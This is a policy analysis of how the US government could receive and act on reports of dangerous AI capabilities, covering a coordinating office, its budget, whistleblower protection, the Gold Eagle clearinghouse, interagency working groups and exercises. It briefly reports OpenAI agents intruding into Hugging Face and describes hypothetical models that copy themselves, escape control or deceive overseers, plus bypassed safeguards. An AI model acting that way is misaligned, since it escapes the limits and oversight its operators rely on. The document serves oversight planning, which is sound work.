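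O'Brien and colleagues would centralise only the reporting. Specialised agencies would still handle the response, and a company with a contact at the health department could still call that person directly. The government already has similar clearinghouses. For example, the National Response Center takes reports of oil and chemical spills, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

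FinCEN also illustrates the main objection to a central office, that it is an attractive target for theft. In November 2026 it disclosed that intruders had accessed a limited part of its systems (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). FinCEN took some systems offline and extended deadlines for the affected banks. Investigators had found no evidence that the intruders reached its main databases. An AI coordinator would hold fewer records, but a foreign intelligence service might want them more.

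Splitting the reports among several agencies would limit what one break-in could expose, but it would also give thieves more places to try. It is better for the office to hold as little information as possible. It shouldn't collect instructions for producing a capability, and it could delete the names of vulnerable programs once their makers have fixed them. Some risk would remain, because even a list of unreleased models and their capabilities would help a spy choose a target.

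A single office could also delay urgent reports, for example if one had to wait over a long weekend for someone to rank it. A deadline for forwarding capability reports would help, and a short one seems realistic because federal agencies already have one hour to tell CISA about certain cyber incidents of their own. The system could also send reports from known developers straight to the lead agency while the coordinator ranks them.

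Political control is harder to guard against. An administration could suppress a report about a company it favours, or leak one about a company it dislikes. O'Brien and colleagues want the office's funding and staffing to protect its independence, but give few details. Congress could give the director a fixed term and have an inspector general check how the office handled each urgent report. Automatic copies to the lead agencies would also help, because no single official could suppress a report. But all these agencies answer to the same president, so some reports should also go to the congressional intelligence committees.

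### Where to put the office

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues saw no obvious place to put the coordinator. In the shorter memo to Congress, Kraprayoon and colleagues chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, mainly because it was already receiving reports under the 2023 executive order. That reason no longer applied once President Trump revoked the order.

| Candidate | Arguments for it in 2024 | Difficulties |
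|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Already received reports; knows AI chips and computing providers through export controls | The order behind those reports is gone; poorly placed to share them widely within government |
| AI Safety Institute (now CAISSI) | Expertise in AI testing; part of NIST, which isn't a regulator | Short of money in 2024; a White House directive reportedly weakened it in 2026 |
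| CISA | Already shares cyber threats with most of the relevant agencies; can hold closed advisory meetings | Has since lost money and staff; less suited to biological weapons |
| Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Access to classified test facilities and nuclear expertise | Much smaller than the other candidates |
| Non-governmental body such as CERT/CC | Could start without a new law and hire more easily | Outside government, though the reports affect national security; may need antitrust protection |

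Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a rival scheme, a voluntary hub for AI incidents that would also accept reports of dangerous capabilities. They chose NIST as the likely host because it works closely with companies but doesn't punish them. Their model is aviation, where pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which runs the reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration but has no power over pilots' licences. They considered CISA too, but saw no reason to believe it had the expertise for chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

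CISA's position has since worsened. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the agency now issues fewer alerts, and he blamed lower "staffing and dollars" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

CAISI looks like the best host of the five, if Congress gives it a clear mandate and its own budget. It has testing agreements with the leading developers and can judge whether a developer has interpreted a result correctly. It would still need secure systems for receiving and distributing reports, which CISA could help it build. Unless its mandate is set in law, another White House directive could change the office's role just as companies are learning to trust it.

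### What $8 million would pay for

O'Brien and colleagues estimated the office's first annual budget by adapting what CISA spends on managing software flaws:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 15 staff at $400,000 each | $6.0 million |
| Technology and infrastructure | $1.5 million |
| Communications and outreach | $0.3 million |
| Training | $0.2 million |
| **Total** | **$8.0 million** |

The office was expected to receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year, so each would cost between $8,000 and $80,000 to handle. Each of the 15 staff would have about seven reports a year at the low end and 67 at the high end. If ten of them worked on reports for 230 days a year, each report would get 23 days of one person's time at the low volume and 2.3 days at the high one. In 2.3 days, one person could read a report, call the developer and pass the report on, but could not investigate a strange result.

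The volume estimate starts from five to ten leading companies that each test their models about four times a year, for a total of 20 to 40 rounds. If every round led to a separate report in each of the six risk areas that O'Brien and colleagues list, the companies would send 120 to 240 reports a year. In a year with 1,000 reports, most would therefore come from whistleblowers and the public. O'Brien and colleagues expect the public's reports to be less credible on average but sometimes important.

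The CyberTipline, the US tip line for online child sexual abuse material, has been cited as a warning about the volume of reports. It received about 36 million in 2023. Online platforms face fines if they fail to report material they find, but risk little by reporting too much. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) found that police struggled to tell which reports to pursue first, partly because many of the reports lacked useful details.

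A capability office would get a tiny fraction of that number, but its staff could have the same difficulty. A good form would help, as would a rule letting the office return incomplete reports. Giving priority to known senders would also save time, but it could delay an important tip from a stranger. Someone should look at every unsigned report within a few days, even if only for ten minutes.

The office would also have to keep reports of software flaws out of its queue. By early November 2026, Anthropic's flaw reports to open-source projects alone numbered about five times the highest estimate for capability reports from all sources in a year.

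Croxton and colleagues put the cost of their hub at $10 million to $25 million a year, though it would handle a much wider range of problems, including discrimination by AI systems. They took the lower figure from the AI Safety Institute's initial funding. For the upper one, they looked at the $73.9 million that the government gave a compulsory reporting programme for cyber incidents in 2024. Neither team based its estimate on an office's actual tasks, so both are rough. O'Brien and colleagues' $8 million looks low mainly because they want extremely strong protection against theft, and $1.5 million for all technology probably wouldn't buy it. But even three times their budget would be small for a federal programme.

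### Why finders stay silent

Even a well-funded office will receive few reports if people who discover dangerous capabilities expect to be hurt by reporting them. O'Brien and colleagues found several reasons people don't report and suggested remedies for most of them.

| Reason for silence | Proposed remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of trade secrets | Exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests; don't collect training methods | An exemption doesn't stop a thief |
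| Punishment by regulators | A legal safe harbour for organisations that report | Congress would probably have to create it |
| Antitrust law | An exemption in law, or a letter from the Federal Trade Commission promising not to act | A letter from one agency doesn't bind other enforcers |
| Damage to reputation | Limits on who learns the sender's identity | Readers may guess it |
| Secrecy law | Legal cover, which the coordinator would develop | No specific solution yet |
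| Non-disclosure agreements | Protection for whistleblowers and an official channel | Employees may still fear for their careers |

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, so a developer might worry that a competitor or journalist will ask for its report. The act already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. O'Brien and colleagues would rely on this exemption, but an agency may have to defend it in court for each record. A new law that exempted capability reports by name would give companies more certainty.

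A safe harbour should protect only the act of reporting. Regulators shouldn't be able to fine Larkfield because its report revealed that L4 can attack hospitals. But if Larkfield then released L4 without safeguards, the report shouldn't shield it from the consequences. A broader safe harbour would let companies gain immunity just by filing a report.

The remedy for reputational damage is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest following the privacy principles that the Department of Homeland Security uses for personal information. Those could protect an employee's name but not a company's, which isn't personal information. Croxton and colleagues would let contributors reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, which would help independent researchers more than the handful of leading developers.

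If a model works out classified facts about nuclear weapons from public sources, the tester who prompted it may have broken the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act by receiving them. Sometimes the test itself is illegal. For example, a chemist can't prove that a model's recipe for a banned drug works without making the drug. The government could let finders report such a result without confirming it, then have cleared staff at a national laboratory confirm it. Finders would also need a written promise that they wouldn't be prosecuted for reporting in good faith.

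Until Congress acts, O'Brien and colleagues suggest using contracts called Information Sharing and Access Agreements, which the Department of Homeland Security already signs with outside organisations. The developer would promise accurate and complete reports, and the agencies would promise to keep them secure, use them only for agreed purposes, withhold them from competitors and tell the coordinator at once about any breach. Such a contract can't override a law that requires an agency to act on what it learns, and it binds only the agencies that sign it.

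### The information-sharing law that keeps expiring

Most of these proposals borrow from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that voluntarily share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. Their reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing doesn't waive legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The act also limits companies' liability, including under antitrust law, and regulators can't use the shared data to take action against them.

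The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it with short-term budget laws. It expired again on 30 January 2026, and Congress restored it four days later (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026. In early November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to renew the act through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

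A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. Paul wants an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to remove speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the act with CISA, the agency with the same initials. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January, though Peters is retiring.

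Accounts of the damage differ. Daniel told Roll Call that existing sharing had not changed much, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs says some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Both accounts are discouraging for capability reporting, because it would be a new kind of sharing and companies' lawyers would have no established practice to rely on.

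It is also unclear how far the act covers AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what is needed but would benefit from an update. A report that a model can hack into power stations might qualify as information about a cyber threat, but one that it can help make a virus more contagious almost certainly would not. Congress could copy the act's protections into a law on capability reports, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, but it should leave out the expiry date.

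### Sharing between companies

Developers can also warn one another without involving the government. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2024 that fear of leaks and uncertainty about antitrust law had made it hard for companies to share test results. They were unsure how much the Frontier Model Forum would do to address this. Six of its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and have since used it, so these obstacles do not prevent all sharing.

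Antitrust law remains a problem because competitors aren't supposed to coordinate their business plans. Telling a rival that an unreleased model can find flaws in banking software also reveals how good the model is and perhaps when it will go on sale. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not usually break antitrust law. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this assurance covers information about capabilities, which is more commercially sensitive, and suggest that the two agencies issue a new statement.

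Sharing through the Forum is most useful when another developer has to act, and less useful for warning a hospital. If one company finds a way to make models ignore their safeguards, other developers in the Forum can test for it the same day. But the information reaches only the six signatories, which don't include Nvidia or SpaceX, although both signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Forum could serve as a temporary coordinator, but its members would then decide what the government learns about their own models.

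### Employees, testers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees may disagree with their company's decision not to report. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found no whistleblower protection for the staff or contracted testers of AI companies, many of whom had signed non-disclosure agreements. They proposed a ban on retaliation and a reporting channel staffed by people who understand AI, since officials on existing government hotlines may not recognise a serious finding. Croxton and colleagues would also forbid employers from preventing such reports.

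California has since acted on part of this. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who work on serious safety risks. Their employers can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't give outside testers the same protection.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

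Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside testing organisation, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, but an outside tester can't do its job well if staff are afraid to speak to it. The case also shows a gap in SB 53, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. A developer and its tester could agree in writing on what staff may discuss and through which channel. Staff would also need a protected way to report to a government coordinator in case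 the company tried to restrict those discussions.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The federal government now has a clearinghouse, but it handles software flaws, not model capabilities. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for flaws so that organisations don't duplicate one another's work. It is also to confirm the flaws found and help prioritise and distribute the fixes.

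The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it used the government's existing powers and resources. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. None of the 2024 proposals had suggested the Treasury as a host. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving information about flaws and prioritizing fixes, CyberScoop reported. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a tool that CISA and the Treasury released in August to identify duplicate reports and help confirm flaws.

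These are early steps, and the number of flaws fixed would be better evidence than a list of activities. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. That help would be valuable because fixes lag far behind discoveries.

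Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share their findings, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that it was unclear at the launch how companies would join or how the government would protect sensitive details. The article adds that banking regulators may eventually refer to Gold Eagle in what they expect of banks. A bank might then hesitate to share a flaw that its supervisor could ask about later. If the 2015 act lapses again, companies would also lose much of their legal protection for sharing flaws.

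A coordinator for capabilities would need to work differently:

| | Software flaws | Model capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What a report describes | A defect in a particular program | Something a model can do, perhaps to thousands of programs |
| How staff check it | Reproduce the flaw | Repeat the tests, with access to the model and specialists |
| Who can respond | Mainly the program's maker and users | The developer, several agencies and whoever might be attacked |
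| What a duplicate means | Extra work to remove | Evidence that the ability is spreading |
| When the case closes | When users have installed the fix | Possibly never, as other developers catch up |

Gold Eagle could still help detect new capabilities. If one model suddenly accounted for a large share of the serious flaws, there would be good reason to ask its developer for a capability report. A monthly count of flaws by model would take little effort and disclose no details of any flaw. However, it would not detect biological capabilities, and it would come too late if the developer had not released the model.

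K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the order's voluntary review of frontier models is a separate scheme. Both schemes cover only cyber threats, so a developer that found a dangerous biological capability today could not rely on either to direct its report. It would have to use its own contacts, perhaps at CAISSI or the health department, and hope that whoever answered knew which other agencies to call.

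## How agencies divide the work and practise together

A developer with a dangerous biological finding should already know which official to call. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the president or Congress choose a lead agency for each kind of threat in advance. Each lead agency would run a standing working group of agencies, companies and civil society organisations. When a threat was reported, the members would first check whether it was real. Between reports, they would write response plans and help improve the reporting standards.

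### A working group for each kind of threat

The proposal has six groups. O’Brien and colleagues call the leads tentative and leave the final choice to the president or Congress.

| Threat | Tentative lead | Some of the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Energy and State departments; the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC); National Institutes of Health |
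| Cyberattacks | CISA | Energy Department and Treasury offices that protect power companies and banks |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department | Several State Department offices; export-control staff from the Commerce Department |
| Deception and manipulation | CISA | Federal Election Commission; the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force |
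| Model autonomy | A team inside the coordinator | Two Treasury offices |

Every group would also include the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) for its knowledge of AI and the White House science office for oversight. The Justice Department would join if a case might lead to prosecution.

O'Brien and colleagues describe how the biological group might respond to their hypothetical virus-design tool. Academic researchers discover that the tool can produce dangerous designs that DNA-synthesis firms would not recognise, and similar tools could be widely available in 6 to 12 months. The lead agency tests the finding in a Defense Department laboratory and calls in the CDC and other members. It may ask the developer to restrict the tool to people at recognised institutions. Agencies and synthesis firms then work on screening for dangerous functions as well as resemblance to known viruses. Meanwhile,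 federal vaccine developers try the tool for their own designs.

In this example the Defense Department and HHS share the lead, but in the list of groups HHS leads alone. Someone has to authorise work on a dangerous virus in a military laboratory, and two lead agencies could each wait for the other to authorise it.

The cyber group has a different problem, which is that it leaves out agencies it may need. Larkfield's invented model L4 found a flaw in software that hospitals use to dispense drugs. CISA's group would receive the report, but its listed members do not include HHS, which is responsible for hospitals, or the National Security Agency (NSA). CISA could invite both, but would then have to brief people who had never attended a meeting. It would be better for the group's list to include, from the start, a contact from every agency that protects essential services.

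### The infrastructure system that the groups copy

The working groups imitate how the United States protects power, water, hospitals and other essential services. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes 16 sectors, each with a responsible agency, such as the Energy Department for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. DHS, acting through CISA, has led or shared the lead in ten sectors and coordinates the whole system. Each sector has had one council for government bodies and another for companies. Many also have a centre where companies share warnings. Most of this cooperation is voluntary, and owners largely decide how much to spend on protection.

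Audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, suggest that choosing a lead agency is easier than coordinating the work afterwards. For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), GAO collected answers from the agencies responsible for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Officials for most sectors said that more guidance and better coordination from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would help them do their jobs. CISA was working on this but had no timetable, so GAO told it to set one. CISA now expects to comply by 31 March 2027, more than four years after the audit.

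A later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), examined how well the same agencies had assessed the risks of AI in their sectors. The agencies had 90 days to complete their first assessments, and all of them submitted at least one. None of the 17 assessments GAO checked fully covered all six basic steps. None measured risk by combining the size of a possible harm with its probability, so no agency could fully match its precautions to the risks. DHS improved its template, but further assessments are on hold while the administration reviews federal preparedness policy. As of July 2026, DHS expected to finish correcting its guidance by 31 March 2027 as well.

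A working group could fail in the same way, filling every seat and submitting every form without producing a usable judgement of the danger. The AI assessments went wrong partly because agencies had little time and incomplete instructions. The group could avoid some of these problems by practising on an invented report before a real one arrives.

The Congressional Research Service found few rigorous studies of whether the infrastructure partnerships work. It cites a 2013 study that found strong, active communities in fewer than half of the 16 sectors. Participation was strongest where companies already had a good trade association and faced a specific threat to their own business. The food industry's first warning centre closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and the industry did not have another under its own name until 2023.

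This is mildly encouraging for groups that work with a few AI developers or DNA-synthesis firms, because those companies can see how the threat concerns them. It is less so for the many small water companies and hospitals that would have to act on a cyber warning. They may never attend a meeting, so each group needs a way to reach them through a regulator or trade association.

### Risks that no agency owns

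Some capabilities are not the responsibility of any existing agency. HHS already works on disease and CISA on network security, but no department has the job of stopping a model that copies itself to new machines and earns money to pay for them. Under the proposal, the coordinator itself would have to deal with such a model. DHS has a similar role in the infrastructure system, where it watches for risks that cross sectors.

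The coordinator's team could track such a model, but an office of about 15 people could do little to stop it. It would need help from companies that rent out computing power, and probably from the FBI. These arrangements would have to be made beforehand, because an escaped model could look like an ordinary break-in at first. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible, according to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). A victim in that position would probably call CISA or the FBI, so staff at both need to know when to bring in the autonomy team.

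The most serious cases would go to the president and the National Security Council, which can direct several departments at once. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for these cases at "hundreds or thousands of fatalities or more" in their main text and at hundreds in an appendix. The choice of deaths as the measure matters more than this difference, because a model that has copied itself to unknown computers may not have killed anyone, and nobody could sensibly estimate how many people it might kill.

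It would also help to send a case to the council if no agency accepts it within a day, if two lead agencies disagree about what to do, or if the response requires a power that no agency has. Some of these cases would turn out to be minor, but the council could return them quickly.

### What happened to the offices on the 2024 list

Several of the offices that O'Brien and colleagues named no longer exist. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office at DHS was listed in the chemical, biological and nuclear groups. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reports that Congress broke it up through the department's 2026 spending law. Its training group went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its radiation scanners to the border agency. A civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led it. Coyle thinks some of these moves make sense but expects the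 work to lose influence within the department.

Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) had warned that the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office would lose its legal authority in December 2023 unless Congress acted. The 2024 list named this office twice, because the nuclear group also included its predecessor, the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office. An act of Congress had already expanded and renamed that predecessor to create the larger office, according to PolicyRisk's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*.

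Other groups have been weakened too. The deception group lost two members when the State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 and the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In July 2023, DHS, which leads the chemical group, lost its power to enforce security standards at chemical plants. The House voted 409 to 1 to renew that power, but the Senate never did. Press reports in 2025 suggested that up to a third of CISA's staff might leave.

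DHS also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025. The council was the legal framework that let officials and companies discuss weaknesses in private, without the open meetings that federal advisory committees must normally hold. The department's AI Safety and Security Board closed with it. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) describes the decision as part of a broader purge of advisory committees.

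After a gap of more than 15 months, a notice due for publication on 1 July 2026 announced a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. CISA manages it and appoints its members, and its meetings are also exempt from the open-meeting rules. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, infrastructure companies had felt blindsided by the closure, and many lost access to threat intelligence and support they had come to expect.

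A relationship that depends on one office can therefore disappear within weeks. Establishing an office in statute gives it limited protection, since the weapons office had its own section of the US Code. A better precaution is to assign the duty to a department's secretary and name a successor office in case the first closes. Agencies and companies could also keep at least two contacts in each organisation and call them every few months to check that they still work there. These steps take little effort, and they also help when someone simply changes jobs.

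### Three invented emergencies

Wasil and colleagues looked for weak points by writing three emergencies and asking how the federal government of 2024 would have handled each one.

- A model speeds up its developer's research tenfold. Tests suggest that it may soon be able to deceive the people overseeing it, but the company continues because it fears a less careful rival. Some employees are alarmed and do not know which official to tell.
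- A developer decides to pause work on a similar model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work itself.
- A company publishes the weights of a model after adding safeguards against requests about biological weapons. Some of its own scientists had objected. Within months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards.

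In the first case, Wasil and colleagues would want the government to halt the model's development, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. In the other two, officials can do little once other people have copies, so most of the useful work has to happen before then.

Wasil and colleagues found problems at each stage. Officials might not hear of the danger, because the 2023 executive order covered the results of formal tests but not worrying observations made during development. A junior official who did hear of it might not know whom to tell. A senior official might then dismiss the report, since faster AI research does not sound like a threat to national security. Even if senior officials took the warning seriously, there might be no plan. FEMA's national preparedness report did not include AI as a risk, and it listed planning, training, exercises and coordination among the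 country's weaknesses for emergencies in general.

Their remedies include regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. They also want a hotline whose staff would recognise an AI emergency, inspectors inside the companies, and an emergency office modelled on the White House's pandemic office. The new office could write plans with clear triggers and run drills.

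This method is good at exposing a missing plan or telephone number. It is a weaker guide to how officials would behave, because the same people wrote the scenarios and judged the response, and no officials acted them out. Still, part of the first scenario is fairly close to a later estimate. In the scenario, the earlier generation of models speeds up research by two to three times, and in 2026 METR calculated almost a doubling from one of Anthropic's indicators.

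### How working relationships are built

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write a response plan for each dangerous capability, saying what they would do and whom they would involve. They also advise developers to then meet those people regularly and run crisis simulations with them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the government's plans include simple flowcharts and contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials. Agencies can also sign agreements with one another about who does what, as they already do in nuclear security.

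In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) explains that to discuss secret subjects with the government, companies need some employees with security clearances, along with secure rooms and computers, as well as a telephone number to call. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. Clearances take a long time to get and are limited to US citizens, so the person who best understands a model may not be allowed to hear why it worries the government. Hersman suggests briefing some people once on a single subject, and writing intelligence reports so that officials can detach a less secret version for wider use.

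Temporary postings between companies and government can spread knowledge in both directions. Hersman proposes that the two sides share the cost of these postings because industry pays so much more. Staff posted from a developer would need strict limits on handling rivals' reports, though, which could rule out some of the best-qualified people. Another option is a reserve of security-cleared experts whom the government could call up in an emergency.

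Agencies can use exercises to test whether these arrangements work. CISA ran two AI exercises in 2024. In June, more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. The second exercise, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of the data company Scale AI, simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA drew on both exercises for its January 2025 guide to the information that companies and agencies should share about such incidents.

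Both exercises started from an incident. An exercise for capability reports should start earlier, before anyone is harmed and while some of the facts are in doubt. For example, the organisers could send the L4 report to the coordinator at five o'clock on a Friday, with one test result missing. They could time how long it took to reach someone at HHS who could act, and count how many listed contacts answered. They could also ask each agency separately which one was in charge, to check that exactly one named itself.

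### Does knowing one another help?

People who work in emergencies are confident that it does, but the evidence for these partnerships is thin, and much of it comes from people who ran them. One example is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which technology companies and officials shared sensitive threat information and planned together. Its founder, who was CISA director from 2021 to 2025, argues in the Oman Observer article that the collaborative showed fierce competitors would cooperate on security if the government brought them together with a clear purpose.

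A founder's praise for a programme is weak evidence that it worked, but the same article's criticisms are more useful. The article says that the collaborative had no regular schedule and that no one was required to act on its findings. It proposes a council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior security officials, who would meet weekly to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. One senior White House official would receive their assessment and have authority to order more tests or an emergency response.

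Weekly meetings would give people plenty of practice at working together and help them notice small gains that build up slowly, which a system built for emergencies tends to miss. The meetings would also take up a lot of senior people's time, and many of those people would probably send deputies after a few quiet months. The council should therefore choose members whose regular job is to follow the subject.

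In June 2026, without agreed procedures for such a case, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models, which the company restored 18 days later. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. One case can't prove that better relationships would have prevented the dispute, especially since Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. But an exercise beforehand could have settled who would make the decision and what evidence they would need.

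### Biological threats have no ready channel

That dispute concerned cyber abilities, for which the government is best prepared. Companies and agencies have shared cyber warnings for decades, and attacks are common enough to give them constant practice. Hersman argues that government and industry have no equivalent channels for biological risks. Real cases are rare, and much of what the government knows about people who seek biological weapons is highly classified.

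Hersman cites a benchmark on which 2025 models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The benchmark measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, so it does not show that an attack is near. But a developer could soon find something more alarming. It would then need to know whether its result matches what real groups are trying to do, and only the government can tell it that.

Export controls make these conversations harder by restricting who may receive information that could help someone make a weapon. A company that sends its findings to the wrong person could face civil or criminal penalties, so its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. The Commerce Department's testing agreements help a little by letting officials examine a model themselves, but don't give developers a general way to see classified intelligence.

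Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where company and intelligence agency staff with security clearances would work together, starting with biology. Companies would contribute test findings and signs of suspicious use, but not identifiable user records. The government would contribute intelligence about real threats. Police and regulators could not use the shared material to punish a company. The center would be modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information from several agencies under legal limits on how they handle data about Americans.

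The two-way exchange is the best part of this idea. In O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, most information flows from developers to the government, and a company that never hears back may put less effort into its next report. The main drawback is that a new centre needs money, secure buildings and perhaps new laws, and Hersman warns that an ideal solution could arrive too late. HHS could start much smaller, for example with a named official at each leading developer and a joint exercise on a virus-design model. That would require far less classified material, and the centre could take over those contacts once it existed.

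### Who is in charge now

The current American arrangement differs greatly from the 2024 proposal. On 4 October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan lists three vice chairs: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The job also puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

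In November Clayton also became acting National Cyber Director, the White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy. The previous director, Sean Cairncross, was leaving, and Trump had chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the next director. Davies is advising Clayton until the Senate confirms her appointment, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

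Under these White House posts, several agencies divide the cyber work. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The Treasury runs the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws. CISA manages the new infrastructure councils, and CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department.

One clear advantage of this arrangement is that a developer with an urgent cyber finding can go to a single official who oversees AI policy, cyber policy and the intelligence agencies, and who can speak directly to the president. This is close to what CISA's former director asked for in August, which was a single accountable official. Clayton had also worked with the National Security Council, the NSA and the cyber director's office before taking the third job, so some of the necessary relationships already exist.

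However, they depend heavily on one person. A company that got to know Cairncross's office during the summer will have dealt with three different directors once Davies takes over. Some companies may also hesitate to share weaknesses with a task force run by the head of American intelligence, because the government could use them to attack others. Hersman's proposed fusion centre would have no part in collecting foreign intelligence, which might ease that worry.

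Biology is the larger gap. None of the officials named as the force's leaders comes from HHS or the Energy Department, which would lead the biological and nuclear groups in the 2024 proposal. Clayton could fix much of this quickly by naming a lead agency for each kind of threat and publishing a contact for it.

### Working with other countries

A hospital in Manchester may use the same software as one in Boston, so a warning that only the US government receives protects only some of the people at risk. The American and British testing institutes agreed to develop tests together, and O'Brien and colleagues ask whether they should also share results. That might be difficult if a company had shown its model to one government on condition that nobody else saw the findings. Differences in privacy and trade-secret law would further complicate sharing.

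Hersman thinks a fully joint centre would take too long to negotiate and prefers a network built on existing ties. The network could begin with the two institutes and later include the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Export controls would be an obstacle here too. Most other countries know much less about these threats and have little access to the leading models, so they would depend on what the two institutes chose to tell them.

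Even close allies may compete for early access. In September 2026 City AM reported a request that American testers see new models first. Most of the leading developers are American, and an American agency can act sooner against a threat to American networks if its testers see the model first. But if British testers have to wait, they have less time to find what the Americans missed, and British hospitals have less time to prepare. The American and British institutes could avoid most of this delay by testing at the same time and dividing the tests between them.

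Relations with China need a narrower approach. Wasil and colleagues recommend informal talks between experts, agreed limits on the most dangerous capabilities and a fast way to communicate in an emergency. The United States took a step towards emergency communication in September 2026, when it announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

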